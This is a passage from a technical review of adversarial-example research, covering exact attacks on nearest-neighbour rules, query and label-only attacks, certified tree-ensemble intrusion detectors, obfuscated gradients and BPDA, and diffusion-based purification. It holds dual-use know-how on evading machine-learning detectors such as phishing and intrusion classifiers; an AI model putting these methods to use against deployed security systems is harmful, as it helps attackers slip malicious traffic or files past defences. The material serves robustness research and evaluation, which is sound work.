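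With a real training set, crossing one bisector may not be enough, because x may then be closer to b than to a but closest to some other point of its original class. To rule this out, the attacker has to move x to b's side of the bisector between b and every training point of that class. The squared length of δ cancels from each of these conditions, so they are linear in δ. Minimising the squared length of δ under linear conditions is a convex quadratic program, which a computer can solve exactly in a reasonable time. The attacker solves one such program for every possible b and keeps the shortest δ.

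That is about 54,000 programs for one MNIST digit, but the distance formula makes most of them unnecessary. If any bisector for some b is further away than the best perturbation found so far, b can't give a better one. With this screening, Wang, Liu and colleagues solved only 2.5 programs per image on average. Without solving any programs, the formula also gives a lower bound on the length of any perturbation that changes the label. Each b has a distance to its furthest bisector, and the bound is the smallest of these distances over all b.

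The table shows the average lengths they found for 100 images from MNIST and 100 from Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small clothing pictures.

| Method | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed minimum from bisectors | 1.370 | 1.073 |
| Exact smallest change | 1.491 | 1.128 |
| Gradient attack on a soft-min surrogate | 1.616 | 1.264 |
| Straight towards a nearby image of another class | 1.851 | 1.446 |
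| Towards the average image of another class | 4.561 | 4.179 |

The surrogate came close to the minimum, exceeding it by 8% on MNIST and 12% on Fashion-MNIST. It took about as long to run as the exact method.

Exact results let the researchers measure the rule's true error under attack. At ε = 0.1 on MNIST it was 27.06%, up from 3.41% on ordinary images. An attack raised a small convolutional network's error from 1.07% to 81.68%. The nearest-neighbour rule was therefore clearly more robust on digits, and no better attack can raise its error rate further. On Fashion-MNIST the advantage almost disappeared, with error under attack of 78.25% for the rule and 81.85% for the network, although the rule's error on ordinary images was already much higher, at 23.47% against 9.36%. Wang, Liu and colleagues don't recommend the rule for more complex images such as those in CIFAR-10, where it makes too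 many errors even without an attack.

### How the number of neighbours and the data matter

Nearest-neighbour classifiers often take a vote among the k nearest training points. *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples* (Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2017) proved that for any fixed k, more training data can make such a classifier less robust. Wherever both classes can occur, the distance to the nearest adversarial example shrinks to zero as the training set grows.

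Suppose 10% of the examples in some region belong to class B, and k is 3. The chance that a given point's three nearest neighbours all belong to B is 1 in 1,000. With enough training data, even a tiny region around an input contains thousands of separate groups of three neighbours, so an attacker can find a point there that the classifier labels B. The classifier's accuracy on ordinary inputs may still be high. The problem doesn't arise in the interior of regions where only one class occurs.

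The vote becomes robust if k grows fast enough with the data. The theorem requires k to be on the order of √(d·n·log n), where n is the number of training points and d the number of components. The classifier's robustness then approaches that of the classifier with the best possible ordinary accuracy, which always picks the more probable class. Leaving out the constants, k would be about 20,600 for 50,000 training images of 784 pixels, or two fifths of the training set. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri consider such values too high for practical use.

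The evidence is inconclusive for the values of k that people use in practice. The number of quadratic programs grows exponentially with k, so Wang, Liu and colleagues could only bound the smallest change. On images of 0s and 8s, its average length was between 2.27 and 2.49 for k = 1 and between 2.18 and 3.79 for k = 9. These ranges overlap, though more neighbours may well have helped.

Removing training points is more practical than adding neighbours. If x is itself a training point a, the distance formula reduces to ‖a − b‖/2, half the distance to the nearest point of another class. Yang and colleagues therefore use what they call adversarial pruning, which removes as few points as possible so that any two remaining points of different classes are at least 2r apart. An input equal to a remaining point is then safe from any change smaller than r. Pruning the data this way also works before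 training trees and forests.

With r = 0.3, pruning increased the average change needed to fool the one-nearest-neighbour rule by a factor of 1.2 to 4.7 over the nine datasets, and the average change needed to fool single trees by a factor of 1.2 to 4.5. Yang and colleagues measured both with exact attacks, so the gains aren't due to failed attacks. Adversarial training made the nearest-neighbour rule less robust on eight of the nine datasets. The averages cover only inputs the classifier got right, so they leave out any accuracy lost through pruning. *When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?* (2020) later proved that, as the training data grow, pruned nearest-neighbour classifiers approach the best achievable rate of answers that are both correct and robust.

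### Attacks that use only queries

An attacker without access to the model can't see its thresholds or training points. If the target returns smooth scores, the attacker can estimate the slope by finite differences, the small probes described in the first section. This takes one query for the original input and one for each component, which is 785 for an MNIST digit and more than 150,000 for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. Mahmood and Rathbun (2021), in *Back in Black*, a survey of black-box attacks, describe a version that uses fewer queries by changing all components at once in random directions. It multiplies each direction by the change in score it caused and averages the results.

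When the score is flat, nearly all of these differences are zero, but the attacker doesn't have to estimate a slope. The Square Attack, the random search that fooled XGBoost in the first section, changes a random group of components by the maximum amount allowed and keeps the change if the score moves in the right direction. Changes this large can cross thresholds, which may be why the method works on trees.

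An attack can also succeed using only the target's labels, because they show where the decision boundary is. The Boundary Attack, which Mahmood and Rathbun call the first prominent attack of this type, starts from an input that the target already misclassifies. It moves towards the original input in small random steps, keeping only those that leave the label wrong. The later HopSkipJump attack needs fewer queries because it also estimates the direction perpendicular to the boundary.

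In this example, the linear SVM again has the score 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5, but the attacker cannot see its scores. The original input (3, 1) has the label +1, and the attacker knows that (0, 0) gets the label −1.

1. By repeatedly halving the line between these points, the attacker finds the boundary at about (1.15, 0.38), which is 1.95 away from the original. Ten queries narrow the position down to about 0.003.
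2. From there the attacker tries a short step in each of four directions. Right and up give +1, left and down give −1. Adding the first two steps and subtracting the other two gives a diagonal direction, only 8 degrees away from the hidden weights (3, 4).
3. The attacker takes a step of length 1.95 against this direction, into the region labelled −1, then searches back along the line to the original. The new boundary point is 1.72 away.

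The shortest possible distance is 1.6, and further rounds would bring the attacker closer to it. The procedure doesn't require a smooth score, so it can also be used against trees and nearest neighbours. However, four trial steps are far too few when there are hundreds of components.

Rajhans and Khawarev tried all three approaches on XGBoost classifiers for four kinds of security data. The table adds HopSkipJump and two more datasets to the average accuracies given in the first section.

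| Data | No attack | Finite differences | HopSkipJump (labels only) | Square Attack (scores) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing addresses, 48 features | 0.981 | 0.980 | 0.653 | 0.362 |
| Network traffic (UNSW-NB15), 43 features | 0.974 | 0.886 | 0.806 | 0.299 |
| Traffic of connected devices, 10 features | 0.998 | 0.973 | 0.516 | 0.460 |
| Encrypted traffic, 83 features | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.894 | 0.438 |

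HopSkipJump ran for only eight rounds of 20 trial steps each. That was nearly enough to match the Square Attack on inputs with ten features, but far too few steps on inputs with 83. Its figures come from 120 inputs and those for the other attacks from 300, so small differences mean little.

Yang and colleagues tested how close a label-only attack can get to the smallest change that alters a model's prediction. They used the attack of Cheng and colleagues, which measures the distance to the decision boundary in one direction and then adjusts the direction to shorten that distance. The distance usually changes gradually with direction, even if the model's output is a step function. The table shows the size of each attack's changes relative to the exact minimum, as a range over the nine datasets.

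| Target | Attack | Size of change relative to the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Single tree | Leaf search, with full access | 1.2 to 5.0 |
| Single tree | Label-only queries | 1.3 to 2.0 |
| One nearest neighbour | Soft-min surrogate, with the training data | 1.5 to 6.4 |
| One nearest neighbour | Label-only queries | 1.4 to 4.8 |

The label-only attack beat the leaf search on eight of the nine datasets and beat the surrogate on seven. The surrogate performed much worse than in the experiments of Wang, Liu and colleagues, perhaps because they measured the largest change to any one component instead of the straight-line distance, or because they tuned the surrogate differently.

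An attack by direct query must start again for every input, whereas one surrogate can serve for all of them. Mahmood and Rathbun cite a label-only attack from 2020, SurFree, that needs 500 queries or fewer per image. At 500 queries each, attacking 13 images would take about as many queries as the 6,400 labels that Papernot and colleagues used to train a surrogate of MetaMind's classifier. An attacker with one malicious file to disguise would therefore do better with direct queries, but one with thousands might prefer a surrogate.

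An attack's success also depends on the type of surrogate. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri used the 2016 query procedure to train surrogates on labels from nearest-neighbour classifiers. Adversarial examples made on these surrogates were less effective than those made with full access to the classifier, and a smoothed nearest-neighbour surrogate worked better than a neural network.

Defenders can use query attacks as well. Rajhans and Khawarev retrained their classifiers after adding Square Attack examples equal in number to a quarter of the training set. On the phishing data, XGBoost's average accuracy under that attack rose from 0.372 to 0.755, while its ordinary accuracy fell by only 0.001. The same retraining slightly lowered a random forest's accuracy under attack on the same data, from 0.769 to 0.720. For neural networks, query attacks mainly serve to check whether a defence has merely hidden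 the gradient.

### Tree ensembles on tabular data

People mostly use tree ensembles for tabular data, such as records of network connections, where an attacker usually can't change everything. Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, point out that attacks designed for images often produce impossible records. For example, a table may represent a connection's protocol with several columns, exactly one of which contains a 1. If an attack adds 0.1 to each column, the record no longer describes any protocol. Their testing tool, AURORA, therefore gives less weight to adversarial examples that break such rules or lie too far from the original record.

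Rajhans and Khawarev did not enforce such rules. Their accuracy figures also include harmless records, which an attacker has little reason to alter.

Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, tested intrusion detectors under tighter rules and reached the opposite conclusion about trees. The attacker could change only 42 of the 82 features, mainly the timing, number and size of the packets sent, and could not change the server's replies. On Zaro's logarithmic scale, an ε of 0.2 let the attacker roughly double a typical feature, and 0.5 let the attacker multiply it by about five. Each detector's threshold allowed false alarms on 1% of harmless traffic.

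Zaro ran the exact method of Kantchelian and colleagues on a random forest of 100 trees and an XGBoost model of 300. A malicious connection counts as certified if the solver proves that no allowed change gets it past the detector. The neural networks have no such certificate, so their figures are the detection rates under the strongest attack Zaro tried.

| Detector | Detected at ε = 0.2 | Detected at ε = 0.5 |
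|---|---|---|
| Random forest, certified | at least 99.8% | at least 98.8% |
| XGBoost, certified | 100.0% | at least 99.3% |
| Convolutional network, attacked | 90.9% | 18.7% |
| Transformer network, attacked | 94.6% | 66.7% |

A better attack could only lower the networks' figures, which would widen the gap. The strongest attack on them was itself a query attack, which tries raising and lowering each feature in turn and keeps any change that reduces the score. On the convolutional network at ε = 0.5, it did slightly better than a gradient attack with full access, which left detection at 22.0%.

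These results are a good reason to choose tree ensembles for this task. They are a better reason than the uninformative gradients cited in *SHIELD-IDS*, because the certificate covers every change within the limit, including those an attacker finds without a gradient.

But it applies to a particular combination of model, features and permitted changes. Zaro suspects that the trees resisted attack because many of their tests use features the attacker couldn't change, though the experiments don't check this. If so, that would explain why the forest that Kantchelian and colleagues trained on digits, where the attacker could change every pixel, was so easy to fool.

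Certified detectors can also fail on attacks unlike any in their training data. When Zaro left one family of attacks at a time out of training, the forest detected on average 76.2% of the unseen family, XGBoost 40.2%, and the two networks 25.8% and 22.8%.

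## 2017–2026: Neural networks with hidden gradients and smooth replacements for the broken part

Zaro's neural networks had no certificate like the one for the tree ensembles, and most proposed defences for neural networks have none either. Their designers instead report how accurate a network remains under the attacks they tried. If the network's gradient is misleading, those attacks fail and the reported accuracy is too high. Since 2017 researchers have lowered many of these figures, often by replacing only the part of the network that spoils the gradient.

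### How training can bend the gradient

A network can mislead a gradient attack even if its output isn't flat. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) found that networks trained on single-step adversarial examples misclassified examples made on other models more often than examples made with full knowledge of the networks' own parameters. One network, trained on MNIST digits with ε = 0.3, misclassified 3.6% of the images made by a sign step on the network itself, but 18.2% of the images made on an ordinary network with a different structure. For another network, trained on ImageNet photographs, the corresponding rates were 26.8% and 36.5%.

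In 2016, Papernot and colleagues saw a clear gap of this kind only when the attack was larger than the perturbations used in training. In the later work on digits, the attack and the training perturbations were the same size.

This happened because the loss rose steeply along the network's own gradient very close to an image, but barely changed further out in the same direction. The slope that a sign step relies on therefore held for only a tiny part of the distance ε.

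Suppose a network labels inputs below 0.5 as A and inputs above it as B, and the attacker starts from 0.4 with ε = 0.15. The loss for class A has a slope of 1 almost everywhere, so the attacker should move right. But within 0.01 of the input 0.4, training has made the slope −10. The sign step therefore goes left, to 0.25, and the label stays A.

The attacker could first move 0.05 in a random direction, then use the remaining 0.10 for a sign step. If the random move goes right, to 0.45, the slope there is 1 and the step ends at 0.55, where the label is B. If it goes left, to 0.35, the step ends at 0.45, which isn't far enough, and the attacker has to try again.

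Such a random start raised the MNIST network's error rate from 3.6% to 34.1% and the ImageNet network's from 26.8% to 64.3%, with no increase in ε.

Perturbations computed on the specially trained MNIST network were also weak against other networks. They fooled an ordinary network of the same design 24.7% of the time, while perturbations computed on the ordinary network itself fooled it 71.4% of the time. When ε was 1, so that the perturbation completely replaced the image, the specially trained network still recognised 43% of the digits. Its gradient often traced the outline of the digit, so the perturbation itself showed which digit it was.

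Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues proposed generating some of the adversarial training examples using other networks whose parameters stay fixed. The network being trained can't weaken those examples by distorting its own gradient. This method made networks much more resistant to transferred examples, but slightly less accurate on ordinary images and under direct attack.

### Three ways to break a gradient

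The networks above learned to mask their gradients. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) studied defences whose design makes masking unavoidable. They called the effect obfuscated gradients and described three kinds.

Shattered gradients come from an operation with no useful derivative, such as rounding, or from numerical errors. The attacker can use the derivative of a smooth function as an approximation.

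Stochastic gradients come from randomness in the defence. If a defence resizes each image by a random amount, every run gives a different gradient, and a step that helps on one run may not help on the next. The attacker therefore averages the gradient over many runs. Ten runs per step were enough against a defence that switches off random neurons.

Vanishing and exploding gradients come from very long calculations, such as when a defence passes the image through a network many times. If each of 20 passes halves the gradient, it shrinks to about a millionth of its size, and if each pass doubles it, it grows about a millionfold. The attacker can avoid the long calculation by searching over different variables. For example, if the defence replaces every image with the closest one that an image generator can produce, the attacker can search over the generator's settings. An ideal version of the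 defence would leave the resulting images unchanged.

### Replacing one layer on the way back

To attack a model with shattered gradients, the attacker runs the real model forwards, including the broken layer. The attacker then backpropagates from the loss to the input, using the derivative of a similar but smooth function for the broken layer. Athalye and colleagues call this Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). Many defences clean up an image before classifying it. The cleaned image looks much like the original, so the simplest replacement for the cleaning step is the identity function, which returns its input unchanged and has a derivative of 1.

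Suppose a defence rounds its input to the nearest multiple of 0.1 and passes the result z to a smooth network that gives class B the probability sigmoid(10·(z − 0.43)). The input 0.4 gets the label A. The ordinary gradient is zero because rounding is flat there. If the attacker replaces rounding with the identity function when computing the gradient, the result is the network's own slope at z = 0.4, which is about 2.4. This is positive, so the attacker increases the input in steps of 0.02.

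| Input | After rounding | P(B) with rounding | P(B) without rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.4 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 0.42 | 0.4 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| 0.44 | 0.4 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| 0.46 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.57 |

The output doesn't change in the first two steps, but the approximate slope still points right, and on the third step the label changes to B. An attacker who left out the rounding altogether would see the label change at 0.44 and might stop there, although the real defence still outputs A. Athalye and colleagues found that using the smooth function in both directions was completely ineffective against one defence and many times less effective against another.

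Rounding moved the boundary from 0.43 to 0.45, which made this input slightly harder to attack. If the network's own boundary had been at 0.47, rounding would also have moved it to 0.45, and the attack would have become easier.

The surrogates of 2016 imitate the whole target, so the attack works only if the finished examples transfer to it. BPDA runs the real model at every step and approximates only the gradient of one layer. But BPDA requires white-box access, while a surrogate can be trained on labels alone.

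### Seven defences out of nine

Athalye and colleagues tested nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. All nine were said to be robust to white-box attacks, but none had a mathematical proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and six of those failed completely while one failed partly. The table shows four of the six that failed completely.

| Defence | Kind of obfuscation | Accuracy in the designers' tests | Accuracy under the new attack |
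|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered | 50% | 0% |
| Image transformations, such as JPEG compression | Shattered, partly stochastic | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which redraws the image with a generative model | Vanishing or exploding | 46% | 9% |

Defense-GAN, the defence that partly failed, replaces each image of a digit with a similar one from an image generator. The attack on it succeeded 45% of the time.

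Thermometer encoding turns each brightness value into a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its designers combined the encoding with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Examples transferred from another model reduced this to 67%, a sign of gradient masking. BPDA reduced it to 30% by treating each jump in the encoding as a ramp. Adversarial training without the encoding kept 47% accuracy at the same ε, so the encoding had made the network less robust, because the network had trained against an attack that was bad at finding its errors.

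The two defences that didn't obfuscate their gradients both used adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the accuracy that their designers claimed.

### Warning signs and what they miss

Athalye and colleagues list five results that should make a tester suspect masking:

- A single-step attack works better than an iterative one.
- A black-box attack works better than a white-box one.
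- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some inputs.
- Random search finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
- Raising ε does not raise the success rate.

In each case an attack does worse than it should. For example, an attacker with no limit on the change can turn every image into the same grey square, from which no classifier can recover the original classes.

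Gomes (2022) ran most of these tests on CIFAR-10 networks in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*. The table gives the accuracy of three of these networks in percent, with ε = 8/255 wherever the perturbation size is limited. The query attack estimates the gradient from the network's outputs, and AutoAttack is a standard suite of strong attacks.

| Attack | Trained on single-step examples | Feature Scatter | Trained on iterative examples |
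|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.0 | 87.0 | 66.0 |
| Single step | 77.0 | 71.5 | 35.0 |
| Iterative | 0.0 | 67.5 | 29.5 |
| Query attack | 1.0 | 67.0 | 39.0 |
| Iterative, no limit | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| AutoAttack | 0.0 | 39.0 | 27.5 |

The network trained on single-step examples was more accurate on images altered by a single-step attack than on ordinary images, and doubling ε raised its accuracy further, to 88.5%. This masking is easy to spot and protected the network only against the weakest attack.

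Feature Scatter, a published defence, is harder to judge. The iterative attack did better than the single-step attack, as expected. The attack without a limit fooled the network every time, and the query attack did about as well as the iterative one. Yet AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 39%, so the iterative attack overstated the network's robustness by almost 30 percentage points. Gomes therefore calls the 2018 signs "quite crude tools", partly because they only give yes-or-no answers, and suggests also looking for a large gap between a single-step attack and stronger attacks.

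Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Guidance Through Surrogate*, attribute masking in Feature Scatter and similar defences to label smoothing. In ordinary training, the network learns to give the correct class a probability of 100%. With ten classes and strong smoothing, it may learn to give the correct class 25% and each of the others about 8%. The researchers trained CIFAR-10 networks on single-step examples with a large random start, varying only the amount of smoothing. More smoothing raised accuracy under a 20-step attack from 0% to about 75%. The effect was much smaller when they trained on iterative examples. They conclude that smoothing flattens the loss near the training images but leaves errors further out.

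Naseer and colleagues' own attack uses a second network, even though the attacker already has the target's parameters. It searches for errors in the target but uses the scores of a surrogate without masked gradients to keep the search from getting stuck. They report that it performs about as well as AutoAttack with much less computation.

### Finely rounded scores and weak tests

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen published defences. Almost all of the designers had tried adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence, but their attacks were too weak.

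One of their examples is an undefended network that rounds its scores very finely. A simple gradient attack then fails, as it does on a tree. The soft nearest-neighbour rule from the first section gives class B a probability of 0.45017 at the input 0.4 and 0.45512 at 0.41. These round to 0.4502 and 0.4551 at four decimal places. An attacker who divides the difference by 0.01 still gets a slope of 0.49, close to the true value of 0.495, and the rule gets the same inputs wrong as it did before rounding.

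An attacker who has the parameters could also delete the rounding. One of the thirteen defences had a similar weakness, because it passed its scores through log(exp(y)). Mathematically this returns y, but on a computer it made the gradients unstable, and removing the operation broke the defence.

Another of the thirteen, k-winners-take-all, was designed to hide its gradient. Each layer keeps only its largest values, for example the top 10%, and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the input can change which values are kept, which makes the output jump, so the gradient is accurate only until the next jump. The designers reported 50.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with adversarial training. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging the gradient over 20,000 random points around the input at each step, and accuracy fell to 0.16%.

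The designers had tested k-winners-take-all with examples transferred from a separately trained copy of the network, which they considered the strongest black-box attack. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues reply that transfer attacks are often weak, because two networks with the same structure can still differ greatly internally. Even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half of the time. If a defence claims 50% accuracy, a transfer attack that fools it 40% of the time can't show that the claim is false, even if it is. Transferred examples can expose masking, but their failure is poor evidence of robustness.

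They make an exception for a surrogate that is almost identical to the target but easier to attack, and count BPDA as a case of this.

### Networks with thresholds by design

Some networks contain hard thresholds for reasons other than defence. Spiking neural networks, for example, use them to imitate the way nerve cells fire. Each unit adds incoming signals to a total called the membrane potential, which gradually leaks away. The unit outputs 1 when the total passes a threshold and 0 otherwise. As in a decision tree, this output is a step function, so its derivative can't be used to train the network.

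Designers therefore train with a "surrogate gradient". Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *MPD-SGR*, use a triangular slope,

h(u) = max(γ − |u|, 0) / γ²,

where u is the potential minus the threshold and γ sets the width of the triangle. With γ = 1, the slope is 1 at the threshold, 0.5 at a distance of 0.5, and zero at distances of 1 or more.

A surrogate gradient is an invented slope for one operation inside the network. The term is easy to confuse with a surrogate model, which is a separate classifier. Like BPDA, a surrogate gradient keeps the real threshold on the forward pass and uses a smooth slope on the backward pass. Anyone who obtains a spiking network trained this way can attack it with the same slope the designer used to train it.

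Jiang and colleagues defend spiking networks by training them so that fewer potentials fall inside the triangle, where the slope is nonzero. If the potentials are normally distributed around the threshold with a standard deviation of 1, and γ = 1, about 68% fall inside it. Moving the mean to two units below the threshold reduces this to about 16%. On CIFAR-10, their method's accuracy was 91.63% on ordinary images. Under an iterative attack, it was 20.55%, compared with 8.55% for the best earlier method in their comparison.

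The gain could be real, because a unit whose potential is far from the threshold needs a larger disturbance to change its output. But the same shift sets the surrogate gradient to zero, so an attack that relies on this gradient could also fail because it has no gradient to follow, even if the network is no sturdier. Attacking with a wider triangle or with queries alone would help separate these explanations. Even if the figure is accurate, the attack still fooled the network on about four images in five.

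Other networks include a hard choice, such as picking the most likely class, in the middle of the calculation. Designers often train these with a straight-through estimator, which keeps the hard choice on the forward pass and uses the slope of a smooth function on the backward pass. BPDA with the identity function applies the same technique to an attack.

*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) uses a straight-through estimator in a defence that labels an image by its distance to a prototype, or typical example, of each class. The defence builds the prototypes partly from the training data and partly from the batch of images being classified, which a conventional classifier first sorts into classes. Wang acknowledges that the defence obfuscates gradients in two ways. The smooth slope poorly matches the hard choice, and a small change to an image can alter the prototypes abruptly,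 so the gradient from one step may be useless at the next.

Wang therefore attacks two smooth surrogates, one that replaces the hard choice with probabilities and one that is just the conventional classifier. Wang also runs the Square Attack, and reports robustness as the lowest accuracy under any of the attacks. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, adding the defence to a leading adversarially trained network raised robustness from 74.1% to 76.4% but lowered accuracy on ordinary images from 93.7% to 91.9%.

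These tests are much better suited to testing the defence than a plain gradient attack. But the gain is fewer than 60 of the 2,500 test images, and an attack slightly better at finding the new network's errors could erase it. An early version that built its prototypes only from the current batch also looked robust until Wang attacked it through the conventional classifier.

### The dispute over diffusion-based purification

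Diffusion-based purification cleans an image before an ordinary classifier sees it. The purifier adds random noise to drown out the perturbation, then removes the noise in many small steps with a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into realistic images. The steps have derivatives, so the output isn't flat, but the calculation is long and random, and differentiating it takes a great deal of memory. *DiffAttack* (2023) gives these as the reasons standard attacks failed. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) recounts that the designers of DiffPure, a well-known purifier, originally reported 70.64% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10.

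BPDA with the identity function works poorly on such purifiers. A purified image looks like the original, but small changes to the input may affect it quite differently. Suppose a purifier replaces two neighbouring pixels with their average, and the classifier's score is 3z₁ − 2z₂. The purifier leaves the input (0.5, 0.5) unchanged, so the identity function seems to be a perfect match. An attacker who uses it raises the first pixel and lowers the second by the same amount, which changes neither the average nor the score. The true gradient is (0.5, 0.5), so raising both pixels would increase the score.

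*DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) computed the true gradient through the whole purifier. To save memory, its software keeps the intermediate images and recalculates each step during the backward pass. Earlier attackers had done something similar, but Kassis and colleagues found errors in their code. In some programs, rounding probably made the backward pass use slightly different time steps from the forward pass. Many attackers had also averaged over too few random runs. With the errors corrected, DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 fell from 62.11%, the lowest earlier figure in their comparison, to 48.05%.

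Both figures come from purifying each finished example just once. Kassis and colleagues also purified each image ten times. When they attacked with the true gradient, DiffPure classified all ten copies correctly for 17.19% of images, and most of them correctly for 39.45%. When they attacked with BPDA instead, the figures were 32.81% and 72.27%, so a tester who relied on BPDA would have found the defence nearly twice as robust.

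Requiring every purified copy to be classified correctly makes sense if an attacker can resubmit the same image many times, as a spammer often can. But the standard is very strict. If each copy independently has a 95% chance of being classified correctly, all 10 out of 10 copies will be correct about 60% of the time, and all 128 out of 128 only about 0.1% of the time.

MimicDiffusion reported 92.67% accuracy under attack. It builds a new image from pure noise and uses the input only to guide the process. The guidance is a gradient, so an attacker needs second derivatives, which standard software ignores by default. The paper's own attack therefore had no meaningful gradient to follow. With the missing derivatives included, all 128 copies were correct for 2.73% of images, and a majority vote was correct for 25.78%. The 2.73% exaggerates the drop because one wrong copy counts as a failure.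 The majority vote avoids this problem, but its accuracy is still far below 92.67%, even allowing for an error of a few percentage points from testing only 256 images.

Critics of purification also disagree about how best to attack it. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) argue in *DiffHammer* that averaging the gradient over all random runs is ineffective, and that the attacker should concentrate on the vulnerable runs. Kassis and colleagues reran this attack on DiffPure with corrected gradients. Majority-vote accuracy was 38.28%, compared with 39.45% under the standard attack, a difference of three images. On another purifier the specialised attack did worse, leaving 25.39% accuracy compared with 16.8% under the standard attack. Correct gradients seem to have mattered more than the choice between the two methods.

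The remaining robustness of diffusion-based purifiers may come mostly from randomness. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) tests an attacker who knows the random noise in advance and concludes that these purifiers largely evade the attack's direction but cannot remove the perturbation.

Kassis and colleagues also designed an attack that spreads smooth changes over neighbouring pixels, which random noise doesn't easily mask. It reduced majority-vote accuracy to between 0% and 3.13% on every combination of purifier and classifier they tried. The attack limits visible change with a perceptual measure instead of an ε, so these figures are not comparable with the others.

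In *TARO* (May 2026), Wesego and Rooshenas accept that standard purification can fail under such attacks and propose a new purifier in response. It adjusts the image repeatedly, guided by versions of it that the diffusion model has cleaned at several noise levels. They report higher accuracy than earlier purifiers under several attacks, including the one from *DiffBreak*. They also warn that an attacker who doesn't differentiate properly through these repeated adjustments will greatly overestimate how robust the defence is.

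Their own purifier treats the cleaned version as a constant during each adjustment, a shortcut that could hide part of the gradient. They ran additional tests to check that the improvement doesn't depend on this shortcut. Given the MimicDiffusion case, the results should still be considered provisional until other researchers have attacked the design.

An attacker may not need the target's exact purifier. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) computed attacks through a diffusion purifier with only three denoising steps, then tested the resulting images on eight other purifiers, ranging from blurring and JPEG compression to DiffPure and MimicDiffusion. At ε = 4/255 the attacks succeeded 80.4% of the time on average, without any queries to the targets.

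In these tests, the attacker had the exact classifier and substituted only the purifier. When Wang, Zheng and colleagues substituted the whole model, by computing a basic iterative attack on one undefended classifier and applying it to three others, the attack succeeded only 2.8% of the time at the same ε. Attacks computed through weak purifiers also transferred poorly to stronger diffusion purifiers.

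## 2017–2026: When transfer works, when it fails and what hiding gradients costs an attacker

A surrogate's usefulness depends mostly on whether its gradient points the same way as the target's and on how far the attacker may move the input. The substitute purifier in the previous section was nearly as useful as the target itself, but other surrogates can be nearly useless.

### Do the signs agree?

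Papernot and colleagues looked for an explanation in the signs of the gradient, since the sign step uses nothing else. If surrogate and target had the same signs for an image, the attacker would compute the same perturbation on either. For each of the 784 pixels in a digit, the researchers counted how often the derivative of the surrogate's loss was positive across the test images, how often the target's was, and how often both were. Call these shares p, q and r. If the two models had nothing in common, r would be close to p·q. The chi-square statistic measures the discrepancy by adding up

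(rN − pqN)² / (pqN)

over all pixels, where N is the number of images. Two random patterns of signs scored 596. The surrogates scored between 61,403 and 88,813, far too high for chance.

The score grows with the number of images, so a huge score doesn't mean close agreement. Suppose N is 10,000, every pixel contributes equally, and each derivative is positive half of the time. A score of 61,403 then means the signs agree about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Even that is useful to an attacker. A step with 59% of its signs right would shift the score of the linear digit classifier in the first section by about 3.5, compared with 19.6 for a step with every sign right and about 0.7 for random noise.

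The statistic is a poor guide to choosing a surrogate, though. Adversarial examples made on the surrogate with the lowest score, which had the same structure as the target, fooled the target most often, 75.74% of the time at ε = 0.4, compared with 61.17% for the surrogate with the highest score. Where in the image the signs agreed mattered more than the score. Agreement was strongest in the centre, where the digit is, and increased as the surrogate was trained.

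### The gradient-alignment formula

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2019), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived how much a transferred attack should raise the target's loss. Write ℓ for the target's loss and ℓ̂ for the surrogate's. For a small perturbation δ, the target's loss is roughly a straight slope:

ℓ(x + δ) ≈ ℓ(x) + δ·∇ℓ(x).

If ε limits the length of the perturbation, the attacker's best step on the surrogate is δ = ε·∇ℓ̂/‖∇ℓ̂‖. Substituting this gives the increase in the target's loss:

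ε · (∇ℓ̂·∇ℓ) / ‖∇ℓ̂‖ = ε · ‖∇ℓ‖ · cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. The length of the surrogate's gradient cancels, so only its direction matters. An attacker who has the target's own gradient gets cos θ = 1. At cos θ = 0 the step achieves nothing, and at negative values it makes the target more confident in the right answer.

Demontis and colleagues call cos θ the gradient alignment and measured it between models that tell handwritten 8s from 9s. Regularisation penalises large weights, which makes a model's output smoother. A strongly regularised neural network had an average alignment of 0.79 with a strongly regularised linear SVM, but only 0.24 with a weakly regularised ridge classifier, a linear model fitted by least squares.

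Suppose the network's gradient has length 2 at some image, and its loss has to rise by 0.8 before the label changes. A direct attack needs ε = 0.8/2 = 0.4. An attack through the SVM raises the loss by 2·0.79 = 1.58 per unit of distance, so it needs an ε of about 0.51. An attack through the ridge classifier raises the loss by only 0.48 per unit, so it needs an ε of about 1.67, more than four times that of the direct attack.

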